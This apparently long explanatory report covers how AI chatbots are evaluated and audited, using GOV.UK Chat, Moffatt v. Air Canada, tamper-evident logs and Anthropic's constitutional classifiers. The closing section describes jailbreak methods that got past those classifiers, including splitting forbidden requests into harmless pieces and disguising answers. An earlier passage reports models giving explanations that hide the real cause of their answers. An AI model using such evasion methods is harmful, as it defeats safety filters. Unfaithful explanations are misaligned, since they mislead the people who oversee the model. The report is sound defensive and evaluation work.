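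The lenient rule avoids penalising phrases such as "apply online to get started", which the guidance may not contain. It also lets through invented details on points the guidance does not cover, a common kind of hallucination. If the model leaves a fee out of its list of truths during extraction, it may give "idk" to a claim with the wrong fee, and that claim will also pass.

Under either rule, a long answer can score well despite a serious mistake. Adding ten supported claims to the passport answer would raise its strict score from 0.7 to 0.85 and its lenient score from 0.9 to 0.95 without removing the contradicted claim. GDS's code counts a score of 0.5 or more as a success, so an answer could succeed even if the sources contradicted half of its claims.

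### A perfect score with no sources

In January 2026, GDS's developers found that a command for running this test could give an answer a perfect score without comparing it with anything. The command has Chat answer a question, then calculates how faithful the answer is to its sources. In an example that chaecramb posted with the proposal, the question was how to apply for a UK passport. The model extracted ten claims from the answer but no truths, because it had received no source text. It returned "idk" for the claims it assessed, explaining that it had nothing to check them against. The score was still 1.0, and the generated explanation stated that the answer fully agreed with the sources.

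A reviewer asked whether an empty list of truths was a concern. Chaecramb replied that DeepEval handled that case the same way, and changed the code to award 1.0 without asking the model for verdicts. The team merged the code on 8 January.

Another developer then found the cause. The code looked up an answer's sources in the database, but the command never saved the answer there, so the search always came back empty. The developer ran the command with the question "How do I start a new business?" before and after a one-line change that made the sources available. The score was 1.0 both times, but the model had found support for the answer only in the second run.

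There is no evidence that this affected the 90% figure, which measures accuracy against GOV.UK's content standards. The fault was in a command that developers run by hand, and it would not have arisen for answers already saved in the database. But the rule for missing sources would give a perfect score to any answer that lost its sources in a similar failure. If 100 of 1,000 answers lost their sources and the other 900 averaged 0.85, the overall average would rise to 0.865. A safer design would report those 100 answers as untested and leave them out of the average. The team could also add a test case with an answer that contradicts its sources, and investigate if the score did not fall.

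### Grounded answers that are incomplete or wrong

Even a correct groundedness score measures only whether an answer agrees with the text the system found. The search may find a general rule but miss the exception, which could be under another heading or on another page. An answer that repeats the rule accurately would then be fully grounded but misleading. A grounded answer would also be wrong if the guidance was out of date.

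Comparing a model's answer with an expected answer makes it possible to detect omissions. Majithia and colleagues count how many of the model's claims the expected answer supports, then calculate precision and recall. If the expected answer to the passport question contained 14 facts and supported seven of the model's ten claims, precision would be 7 out of 10 and recall 7 out of 14. The F1 score, which combines them, would be 0.58, compared with a strict groundedness score of 0.7. The method counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, so an answer that stated one fact in seven ways would get the same recall as one that stated seven facts. However, Majithia and colleagues found few overlapping claims when they checked a sample.

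Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat found answers that left out important conditions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that staff at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked Chat a series of common tax questions in May 2026. Chat gave a good answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. It also said that a person who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, but the tax authorities generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

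The staff also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment. Chat answered no, which is right only if the person's total taxable income is below the £35,000 threshold, and the pension might not be their only income. Later in the answer, Chat suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG warned that some people would read only the first line.

The tax lawyer Dan Neidle found a similar problem, LBC reported in *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice despite 90%* (2026). He asked Chat whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his entitlement to tax-free childcare. Chat said he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. The limit is £100,000, but the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory points out in *The model is not the service* (2026) that it excludes only people above that figure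 and is based on adjusted net income, which can differ from salary. Chat's conclusion could therefore have been correct for him, although its reason was false. Someone who relied on that reason and accepted a larger rise could lose the benefit.

These reports do not include the passages that Chat's search found, so nobody outside GDS can tell whether the model ignored a condition in the guidance or never received it.

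The tests also do not disprove the 90% figure. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax but stressed that its sample was much smaller and covered only one subject. If 14 of 20 answers in such a test were right, the 70% score would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The examples are better evidence of the consequences of mistakes than of how often they occur. As Bearing & Course Advisory notes, an overall accuracy rate does not show whether the remaining errors concern minor details or decisions about tax, benefits and visas.

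### Errors by the judge

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that language models' scores commonly matched human judgement more closely than other automatic measures did. But a language model used as a judge can rank answers in roughly the right order and still pass too many of them.

Suppose that 86% of a chatbot's answers are good, and that an LLM judge passes 99% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. It will report a pass rate of 92%:

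observed rate = 0.86 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.9214

Testing more answers would narrow the margin around 92% without bringing the estimate any closer to 86%. The developer can correct the result if the judge's own error rates are known. Here *g* is the share of good answers that the judge passes and *b* is the share of bad answers that it passes:

true rate = (observed rate − *b*) ÷ (*g* − *b*) = (0.9214 − 0.50) ÷ (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.86

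In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. A 10-point rise in the true rate would appear as a rise of only 4.9 points.

To estimate *g* and *b*, people have to label some of the answers the judge scored. A random sample of 100 would contain about 14 bad answers. If the judge passed seven of those, the estimate of *b* would be 50%, with a margin of error of 26 points. The corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. With 100 bad answers, the range would narrow to about 82% to 88%. Reviewers can look for more bad answers among those that seem likely to be wrong, but if they find only the obvious ones, they will overestimate how well the judge catches errors.

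*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, applies the correction to LLM judges and calculates a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both the test results and the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, a related method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average score over a large set of answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a smaller random sample. If the judge passed 92% of 10,000 answers, and people's pass rate on the sample was six percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimate would be 86%.

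The results in CitizenQuery show why a judge needs this kind of check. Majithia and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to extract and verify claims, and found that it agreed strongly with human judgements on a sample of 100 outputs. However, answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the tested models, contained on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers, yet its median F1 score was 0.92. A score that high means the judge accepted at least about 86% of the claims. If an expected answer had ten facts and the model's answer had 27 claims, the judge must have found support for about 23 claims in those ten facts. Several claims can follow from one fact, but a judge that accepted unsupported claims would produce the same result.

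Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models under test, and the authors caution that it may have favoured its own answers. GDS's faithfulness test avoids that arrangement by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to judge Chat's answers, which Anthropic's Claude writes.

### Testing against attacks

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts among the 26,508 questions in its two public pilots, or about 1.9%. A random sample of 1,338 questions would contain about 26 attempts and would probably miss some types of attack. If all 26 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

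Developers therefore build a separate adversarial test set of inputs designed to make the system break its rules. GDS worked on such attacks with two government teams, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests and a separate security review before the app pilot both found that Chat was generally resilient, but concluded that no one could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

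The failure rate on an adversarial test set depends on which attacks the testers choose, so they cannot use it to estimate how much harm occurs in production traffic. If 20 of 400 attacks succeed, the rate is 5%. If the testers then add 100 attacks of the most effective kind and 25 of those succeed, the rate rises to 9%, although the system has not changed. To estimate harm in real use from this rate, the team would need to know how often each kind of attack occurs and how skilled the attackers are. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same attacks, and each successful attack shows developers something to fix.

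Attacks are also only one source of harm. GDS wrote in 2024 that people who use Chat normally are highly unlikely to see inappropriate output, since a jailbreak takes deliberate effort. GDS could not use its adversarial tests to estimate how many ordinary users receive a misleading answer about tax. It would need the representative set or a sample of real conversations, like the one OpenAI used to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, described in a later section.

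GDS reported that its guardrails stopped all 508 attempts, but a small chance of success could remain. If each attempt had the same chance *q* of succeeding, the probability that all 508 would fail is (1 − *q*)^508. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.6%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

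The limit is valid only if the attempts were independent. One person might have tried the same trick 50 times with small changes in wording. If the 508 attempts amounted to only 20 different attacks, the upper limit would be about 14%.

It also assumes that GDS noticed every success. If its reviewers would have recognised only half of them, the limit would double to about 1.2%. How GDS counted attempts matters even more, and it has not published its method. If it counted only the questions that its guardrails flagged, any jailbreak they missed would not be counted as an attempt or a success, and the guardrails would have a perfect record however many attacks they missed. To rule this out, people would have to look for attacks in a random sample of the questions that the guardrails allowed.

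### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. GOV.UK Chat has already moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, and GDS designed the system so that it can adopt new ones. A new model may follow the same instructions differently, and an attack that failed against the old model may work against the new one. The team therefore needs to repeat both the adversarial and the representative tests after changing models.

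Running both versions on the same questions lets evaluators compare individual answers and see changes that an average would hide. In this invented example, accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 76% to 90%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Old version wrong | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The new version is much better overall, but it gets 40 questions wrong that the old version got right. If many of those questions concern the same benefit, the team may want to fix the problem before the release. It should also use the same judge for both versions, since changing the judge could itself change the scores. Even then, the team may need to check the judge against human reviewers again, because it may be worse at spotting the new model's mistakes.

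Chat's answers can also change when nobody touches the code, because GDS updates the search index each time someone publishes or edits a relevant page on GOV.UK. The new tax year began on 6 April 2026, three weeks after GDS announced its 90% figure and before the official launch in May. When a tax threshold changes, scoring against last year's ideal answers will mark correct answers as wrong and outdated ones as right. If each ideal answer links to its source pages, as CitizenQuery's expected answers do, software can list which answers an edit may affect. An expert can then correct them before the team reruns the questions.

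## Air Canada's chatbot: the records needed to review one answer

When a customer complains about a wrong answer, a reviewer has to find out why the system gave it. The reviewer needs a record of what the system did on that occasion, because an accuracy rate only describes the system's answers as a group.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about one answer from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). All amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars.

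### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in a passenger's immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

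The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the airline's "Bereavement travel" web page. The reply contradicted the policy on that page, under which customers could not claim the reduced fare after completing their travel.

Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day for $794.98 and the return flight five days later for $845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline and, by Moffatt's account, an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the fare later.

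Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The representative added that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal.

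### What each side could prove

The tribunal decided the case from written evidence, without an oral hearing.

| Question | Moffatt's evidence | Air Canada's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot tell Moffatt? | A screenshot of the reply | Nothing to contradict it |
| What was the airline's policy? | None needed, as both sides agreed that the fares existed | A screenshot of part of the web page |
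| Did the contract protect the airline? | None | A description of its terms, without the text |
| How much was the bereavement fare? | An account of the phone call | None |
| How did the chatbot work? | None | None |

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. He relied on a general description of chatbots as automated systems that respond to a person's input, so the decision does not establish whether this one used a language model. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply may have come from a script that an employee wrote.

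Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

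Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The link to the correct page did not help the airline's case, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. GOV.UK Chat also relies on users to follow its links, but it tells them to check its answers. Rivers mentioned no such warning on Air Canada's site.

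The chatbot's reply was misleading whatever had caused the error, so a full technical record would probably not have changed the outcome. Records of careful testing might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the airline produced none. In a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

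When a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good explanation, a tribunal may infer that the evidence would not have helped that party. Rivers drew this inference against Air Canada about the size of the discount, but not about how the chatbot worked. He reasoned that the airline would have provided evidence of a different bereavement fare if it had any, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

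The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two addition errors. The ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, but the decision uses $1,630.36. The fare, charges and tax for the outbound flight at the bereavement rate add up to $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. A reader can find both errors because Rivers listed every component of the calculation, whereas nobody could check the chatbot's answer in the same way.

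### A trace of the answer

Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have found it much harder to prove what the chatbot wrote. A company can keep its own evidence by saving a trace of each request. The trace should include provenance metadata, which records where each part of the result came from.

The trace below is an example in which all values are invented. It assumes that the chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation. Several entries include a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash, so a reviewer can use it to confirm which version the system used. Real hashes are much longer than these.

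| Item | Invented value | Standard OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 7c41 | Trace ID |
| Time | 11 November 2022, 18:42:07 UTC | Start time |
| Question | "Can I claim the bereavement fare after my trip?" | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Model version | Requested "support-chat"; answered by "support-chat-2022-10" | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Prompt version | "customer-support", version 14 | `gen_ai.prompt.name` for the name; none for the version |
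| Retrieved passage A | "Bereavement travel", version 8, hash b81f, relevance 0.91 | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` for the identifier and relevance; none for the version or hash |
| Retrieved passage B | "Ticket refunds", version 21, hash 30ce, relevance 0.84 | As for passage A |
| Guardrail | Grounding check, version 3; score 0.74; blocks below 0.70; decision "allow" | None |
| Answer shown | "You can apply within 90 days, even if you have already travelled." | `gen_ai.output.messages` for the model's output |
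| Links shown | "Bereavement travel" | None |

If the guardrail changes an answer, the trace should record both the model's text and the text that the customer sees.

The airline also has to keep the full text of the page and the prompt. A reviewer can use the hash b81f to confirm that an archived copy of the page is the one the model received, but nobody can reconstruct the page from the hash. Nor can anyone reconstruct the prompt from its version number, 14.

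How long the company keeps these records also matters. Moffatt sent the screenshot 86 days after the conversation, and the tribunal issued its decision 460 days after the conversation. A log deleted after 30 days would have been gone before the screenshot arrived. Even if the company had kept logs for 12 months, as GDS did for the GOV.UK Chat pilot, the conversation would have been deleted about three months before the decision, unless someone had saved a copy when the dispute began.

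### Common field names: OpenTelemetry

The right-hand column of the table uses names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common way for software to record its own operation. In OpenTelemetry, a trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a search, with its start time, end time and named fields called attributes. Spans can contain other spans. The invented trace would have one span for the whole request, containing separate spans for the search, the model's work and the guardrail.

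OpenTelemetry also publishes lists of agreed attribute names, which it calls semantic conventions. If two companies both store the name of the responding model in `gen_ai.response.model`, an auditor can use the same software to examine both sets of traces. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from the database company Greptime, dates the project's work on generative AI to April 2024. The first conventions covered calls to a model, and later versions added agents, tools and document retrieval.

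OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* distinguishes the model that the software requested from the one that generated the response. A developer may request a general name such as "gpt-4", and the provider may use a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later points the general name at a newer version, the chatbot's answers may change even though the developer changed nothing. A log with only the general name would not show that the model had changed.

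The standard fields omit some of what a reviewer of the bereavement answer would need. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, *Gen AI*, has a field for retrieved documents that should include each document's identifier and relevance score. It has no separate field for the document's version or hash, the prompt's version or a guardrail's decision. Developers can add such fields, but other companies' tools may not recognise them.

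Microsoft has written its own extension for guardrails. Its software creates a separate span for each guardrail, inside the span for the operation the guardrail protects, so if several guardrails check the same answer, a reviewer can see which one blocked it. Each guardrail's span can hold the decision, a reason for it, and the category, severity and score of any risk.

OpenTelemetry has moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. They still have "Development" status, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, so the names they define may change. An organisation that keeps traces for years should record which version of the conventions it used.

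### Sources and responsibility: W3C PROV

An OpenTelemetry trace shows which operations ran and when. A reviewer may also want to know who wrote the policy page, which version it replaced and who was responsible for the chatbot's instructions. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general model for such information. The model can describe the history of anything from a data file to a painting, and was not designed for AI.

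| PROV type | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or other thing with some fixed aspects | The question, version 8 of the page, version 14 of the prompt, the answer |
| Activity | Something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities | The search, the writing of the answer, the grounding check |
| Agent | Someone or something with responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | The airline, the employee who edited the page, the chatbot software |

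PROV connects these with a small set of relations. In the example, the writing of the answer *used* version 8 of the page, and the answer *was generated by* the writing. Version 8 is a *revision* of version 7. An entity has fixed aspects, so each version of the page needs its own entry. If the record listed only "the bereavement page", a reviewer could not tell which policy the page contained that day.

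PROV also separates *used* from *was derived from*. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Likewise, the model received "Bereavement travel", but the passage may not have influenced the answer. Software can record automatically that a passage went into the model, but anyone who claims that the answer derived from the passage has to show that it influenced the answer.

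Under PROV, software can be an agent, and one agent can act on behalf of another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Recording a chatbot as an agent therefore does not by itself support Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An airline could use PROV's delegation relation to record that the chatbot acts for the customer service department. A reviewer could then see from the record whom to ask, though it would not settle who is legally liable.

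### Four causes of the same wrong answer

The chatbot could have given the wrong bereavement answer for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. A reviewer can use a trace to tell these causes apart. Outside testers of GOV.UK Chat's tax answers had trouble doing this because they could not see what its search had found.

| Cause | Evidence in the trace | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The search did not find the right page | "Bereavement travel" is missing from the retrieved passages | Improve the search |
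| The page was out of date | The passage is version 7, but the airline had already published version 8 | Update the search index when a page changes |
| The model misread the page | The passage is current and rules out later claims, but the answer allows them | Change the prompt or the model, and add the question to the test set |
| A check failed to act | The guardrail did not run, gave a wrong answer a passing score, or blocked an answer that the system delivered anyway | Correct the software, the detector or the threshold |

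In the invented trace, the search found the current version of the right page, which ruled out claims after travel, but the model's answer contradicted it. The "Ticket refunds" page might have contained a 90-day deadline for ordinary refunds, and the model might have applied that deadline to bereavement fares. The grounding check then scored the answer 0.74, just above the minimum of 0.70, and allowed it. The airline should repair both the model's error and the check's failure to catch it, because a better model will still make some mistakes and the check will still miss some.

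If the passage had been an outdated version that allowed claims after travel, an answer that repeated it would have been grounded, and the guardrail would not have been at fault. Raising its threshold would then have blocked more good answers without preventing the mistake.

A reviewer sometimes needs evidence from outside the trace. If the search missed "Bereavement travel", the reviewer has to check whether the page was in the search index that day. The airline may also have changed its policy without updating the page. The passage would then match the website, and the reviewer could find the error only by checking the airline's policy documents.

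The reviewer can test a suspected cause by running the question again with one change. If the model answers correctly when it receives "Bereavement travel" without "Ticket refunds", the refund page probably caused the error. The reviewer should repeat both versions many times, since the model's answer may differ on each run.

A trace can also help other customers. After Air Canada's representative admitted the mistake in February 2023, traces would have let the airline search for everyone who had received a similar answer. The decision does not record how many people had received one or whether the airline contacted them.

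### Choosing which traces to read

Most wrong answers never lead to a complaint, so reviewers also have to look for them. Reading a random sample of traces lets them estimate how often the system is wrong. They can also pick traces that seem likely to contain faults, such as those of answers about refunds or deadlines, answers that barely passed the guardrail, and answers based on a recently edited page. Reviewers find more faults this way for the same amount of reading, but the error rate among these traces does not apply to the whole system.

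Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong. Software flags 5,000 answers as risky, and 1,000 of those are wrong. Reviewers read 400 answers chosen at random from the whole month and 400 chosen from the flagged ones.

| Sample | Answers read | Wrong answers expected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Risk-based | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Both mixed together | 800 | 88 | 11% |

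The random sample estimates the true rate with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The risk-based sample gives developers ten times as many mistakes to study. The mixed figure of 11% is more than five times the true rate.

The mixed figure can also change when the chatbot has not. If reviewers read 200 random answers and 600 flagged ones the next month, they should expect 4 + 120 = 124 wrong answers out of 800, or 15.5%. A manager comparing the two months might conclude that the chatbot had become much worse, when the reviewers had only read a larger share of flagged answers.

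Reviewers should therefore label each trace with the reason they chose it and report the two samples separately. They can combine the samples only by weighting them, as in the earlier example about visa questions. If about 1.05% of a random sample of unflagged answers are wrong, giving that sample a weight of 95% and the flagged answers a weight of 5% again produces a combined error rate of 2%.

Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 5,000, a sample of 400 has only about an 8% chance of including it. But a team that read only flagged answers would never see the 1,000 wrong answers that the software failed to flag. Those answers could reveal new kinds of mistake for the team to add to the flagging rules.

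Some operators also save money by storing only a sample of traces. A company that kept a random 1% could still estimate its error rate, but it would have a 99% chance of having no trace of a particular disputed answer. It could instead keep a short record of every request, with the versions, hashes and decisions, and store the full text of only some.

### Protecting the log from changes

A company that keeps its own logs could alter them after a complaint. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian of Brown University propose a design that makes such changes detectable. Their three-layer log covers the whole life of a system, including who approved each version and how customers used it.

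The capture layer automatically collects technical events, such as a new deployment, a changed prompt or a triggered guardrail. People enter their own decisions, including approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control), each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. For the bereavement answer, a reviewer could find out who had approved the threshold of 0.70 and whether that person had seen any test results.

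The store layer keeps the events in order in a log that allows new entries but no edits. Each entry has a time, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also contains the previous entry's hash and its own hash, which software calculates from the entry's content and the previous hash. This links the entries into a chain.

In a toy version, a number represents the content of each entry and the starting value is 1. To get each hash, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new content and keeps the last two digits.

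| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves prompt 14 | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| Chatbot answers the customer | 45 | 7 × 19 + 45 = 178 | 78 |
| Employee edits the page | 30 | 7 × 78 + 30 = 576 | 76 |

If someone later changes the content of the chatbot's entry from 45 to 46, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 79, but the log contains 78. If the person also replaces 78 with 79, the next entry no longer matches, because its hash should now be 83. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later hash. Anyone could find another number that gives the same hash in this toy formula, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

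The use layer lets auditors check the chain, filter the entries and compare versions of the system. An auditor could select every chatbot event between two dates and see whether someone had changed the chatbot's prompt before the disputed answer. The company can also export part of the log for an outside investigator and record who received it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relied on such records in its August 2026 review of an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

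Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that developers can add this kind of log to common tools with little new code. The library shows that the design works on a small scale. They leave to future research how auditors would use the log and whether it would change developers' behaviour.

Someone who controls the whole log can still defeat a hash chain by altering an old entry and recalculating the hashes from that point on, which produces a new chain with no errors. The paper proposes that each writer sign entries cryptographically, or that the company register hashes with an outside timestamping service. An auditor could then compare the log with a hash that the company cannot change.

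Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the toy log would still be a valid chain without its last line. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but replaying it reveals missing entries at the end only if the auditor knows the latest hash or the expected number of entries from another source.

Auditors also cannot use a chain to find an event that the software never recorded, or to confirm that an entry was true when written. They can look for missing events by comparing the log with an independent count. If the web server received 10,000 questions for the chatbot and the log contains 9,970, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 30.

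### Finding a cause after the event

Even with a complete log, a reviewer may be unable to reproduce an answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Some providers let developers set a "seed" that controls this randomness, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are more likely to return the same result. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version by the time a dispute reaches a tribunal.

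One correct replay is weak evidence that the system works. If the chatbot gives the wrong bereavement answer 5% of the time, a single replay has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The reviewer would need 59 independent replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replays can show how often the same system would repeat the mistake, but the reviewer still needs the original trace to establish what the customer was told.

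The reviewer could ask the model why it gave the answer, but the explanation may not be the real reason, as with GOV.UK Chat's guardrail. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct choice was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Even if a log records a model's stated reasons accurately, a reviewer should test them by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

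The cause may also lie in the model's training. The chatbot might have learned a 90-day rule from another airline's website and repeated it despite the passage it was given. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a research survey by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), reports that language models cannot currently trace an output back to the original training data. A trace can show that none of the retrieved passages contained the rule, but not where the model learned it.

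### Personal data in the log

A more detailed trace may reveal more about the customer. Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares the day a family member died, and later sent the airline a death certificate. A log of such conversations would hold sensitive information about thousands of people, most of whom will never complain.

For this reason, OpenTelemetry's conventions make the text of questions, answers and instructions an optional part of the trace. With the default settings, a reviewer could see which model had answered Moffatt and when, but could not read the answer. According to Greptime, developers can record the text in the trace, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. With separate storage, the company can restrict access to the text and delete it earlier than the rest of the record.

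A company could also keep only a hash of each answer. The serving tool in Ojewale and colleagues' library records hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. If a customer later supplied the text of an answer, the company could hash it and check the result against the log. The customer would need to have saved the whole answer exactly, because the hash would not match if a single character differed. Moffatt's screenshot might have been enough.

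Hashing does not make personal data anonymous either. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so someone with access to the log could hash every one and look for a match. Companies therefore need to control who can read the hashes as well as the text, and delete both once they have no reason to keep them. Some companies are also legally required to keep logs or explain decisions, which a later section covers.

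## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: a filter on every exchange

Nobody can take back instructions for making a chemical weapon once a user has them, so Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to stop such answers before they are complete. It does this with filters called constitutional classifiers and has described two generations of them in detail.

The filters are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. A person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so a method that works only sometimes is much less dangerous. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%.

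### Training a filter on written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. In the rules for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both sides of the line.
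2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
3. Developers train the classifiers on the labelled examples, together with a pool of harmless material that teaches them what to leave alone.

When a new kind of attack appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting data by hand.

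The 2025 design had two classifiers. One scored the user's input, and the other scored Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if that estimate passed a threshold.

Unlike GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail, this design allows streaming, but the user keeps any text that appeared before the stop. In one test, a software fault also let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

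### The tests of the 2025 version

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No jailbreak they reported got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

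The team then built a version with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and many more examples of harmless content. Its rules covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

The 86% is high partly because the researchers discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. In a sample of prompts from the earlier human attacks, only about 14% succeeded against Claude without classifiers, and the prototype's two classifiers reduced that to 0.5%. Many of those attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filter, so an unprotected model often gave them nothing harmful. As with GOV.UK Chat's adversarial tests, neither 4.4% nor 0.5%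 is the chance that a real attacker will succeed.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to make the improved system answer eight forbidden questions. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because participants could check each answer with an automatic grader and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

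### The 2026 version, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to reassemble, or have Claude write its answer in disguised language. The output classifier could miss a disguised answer because it examined the answer without the question.

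These attacks also made Claude less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that other attackers could find methods that reduced Claude's performance less.

The new system checks an exchange in four steps:

1. While Claude processes a conversation, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to produce a score for harmfulness.
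2. If the score is low, Claude continues its answer. About 94.5% of traffic goes no further than this.
3. If the score is high, a stronger classifier examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic trained this classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is above a second threshold.

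The combined score is a weighted average:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

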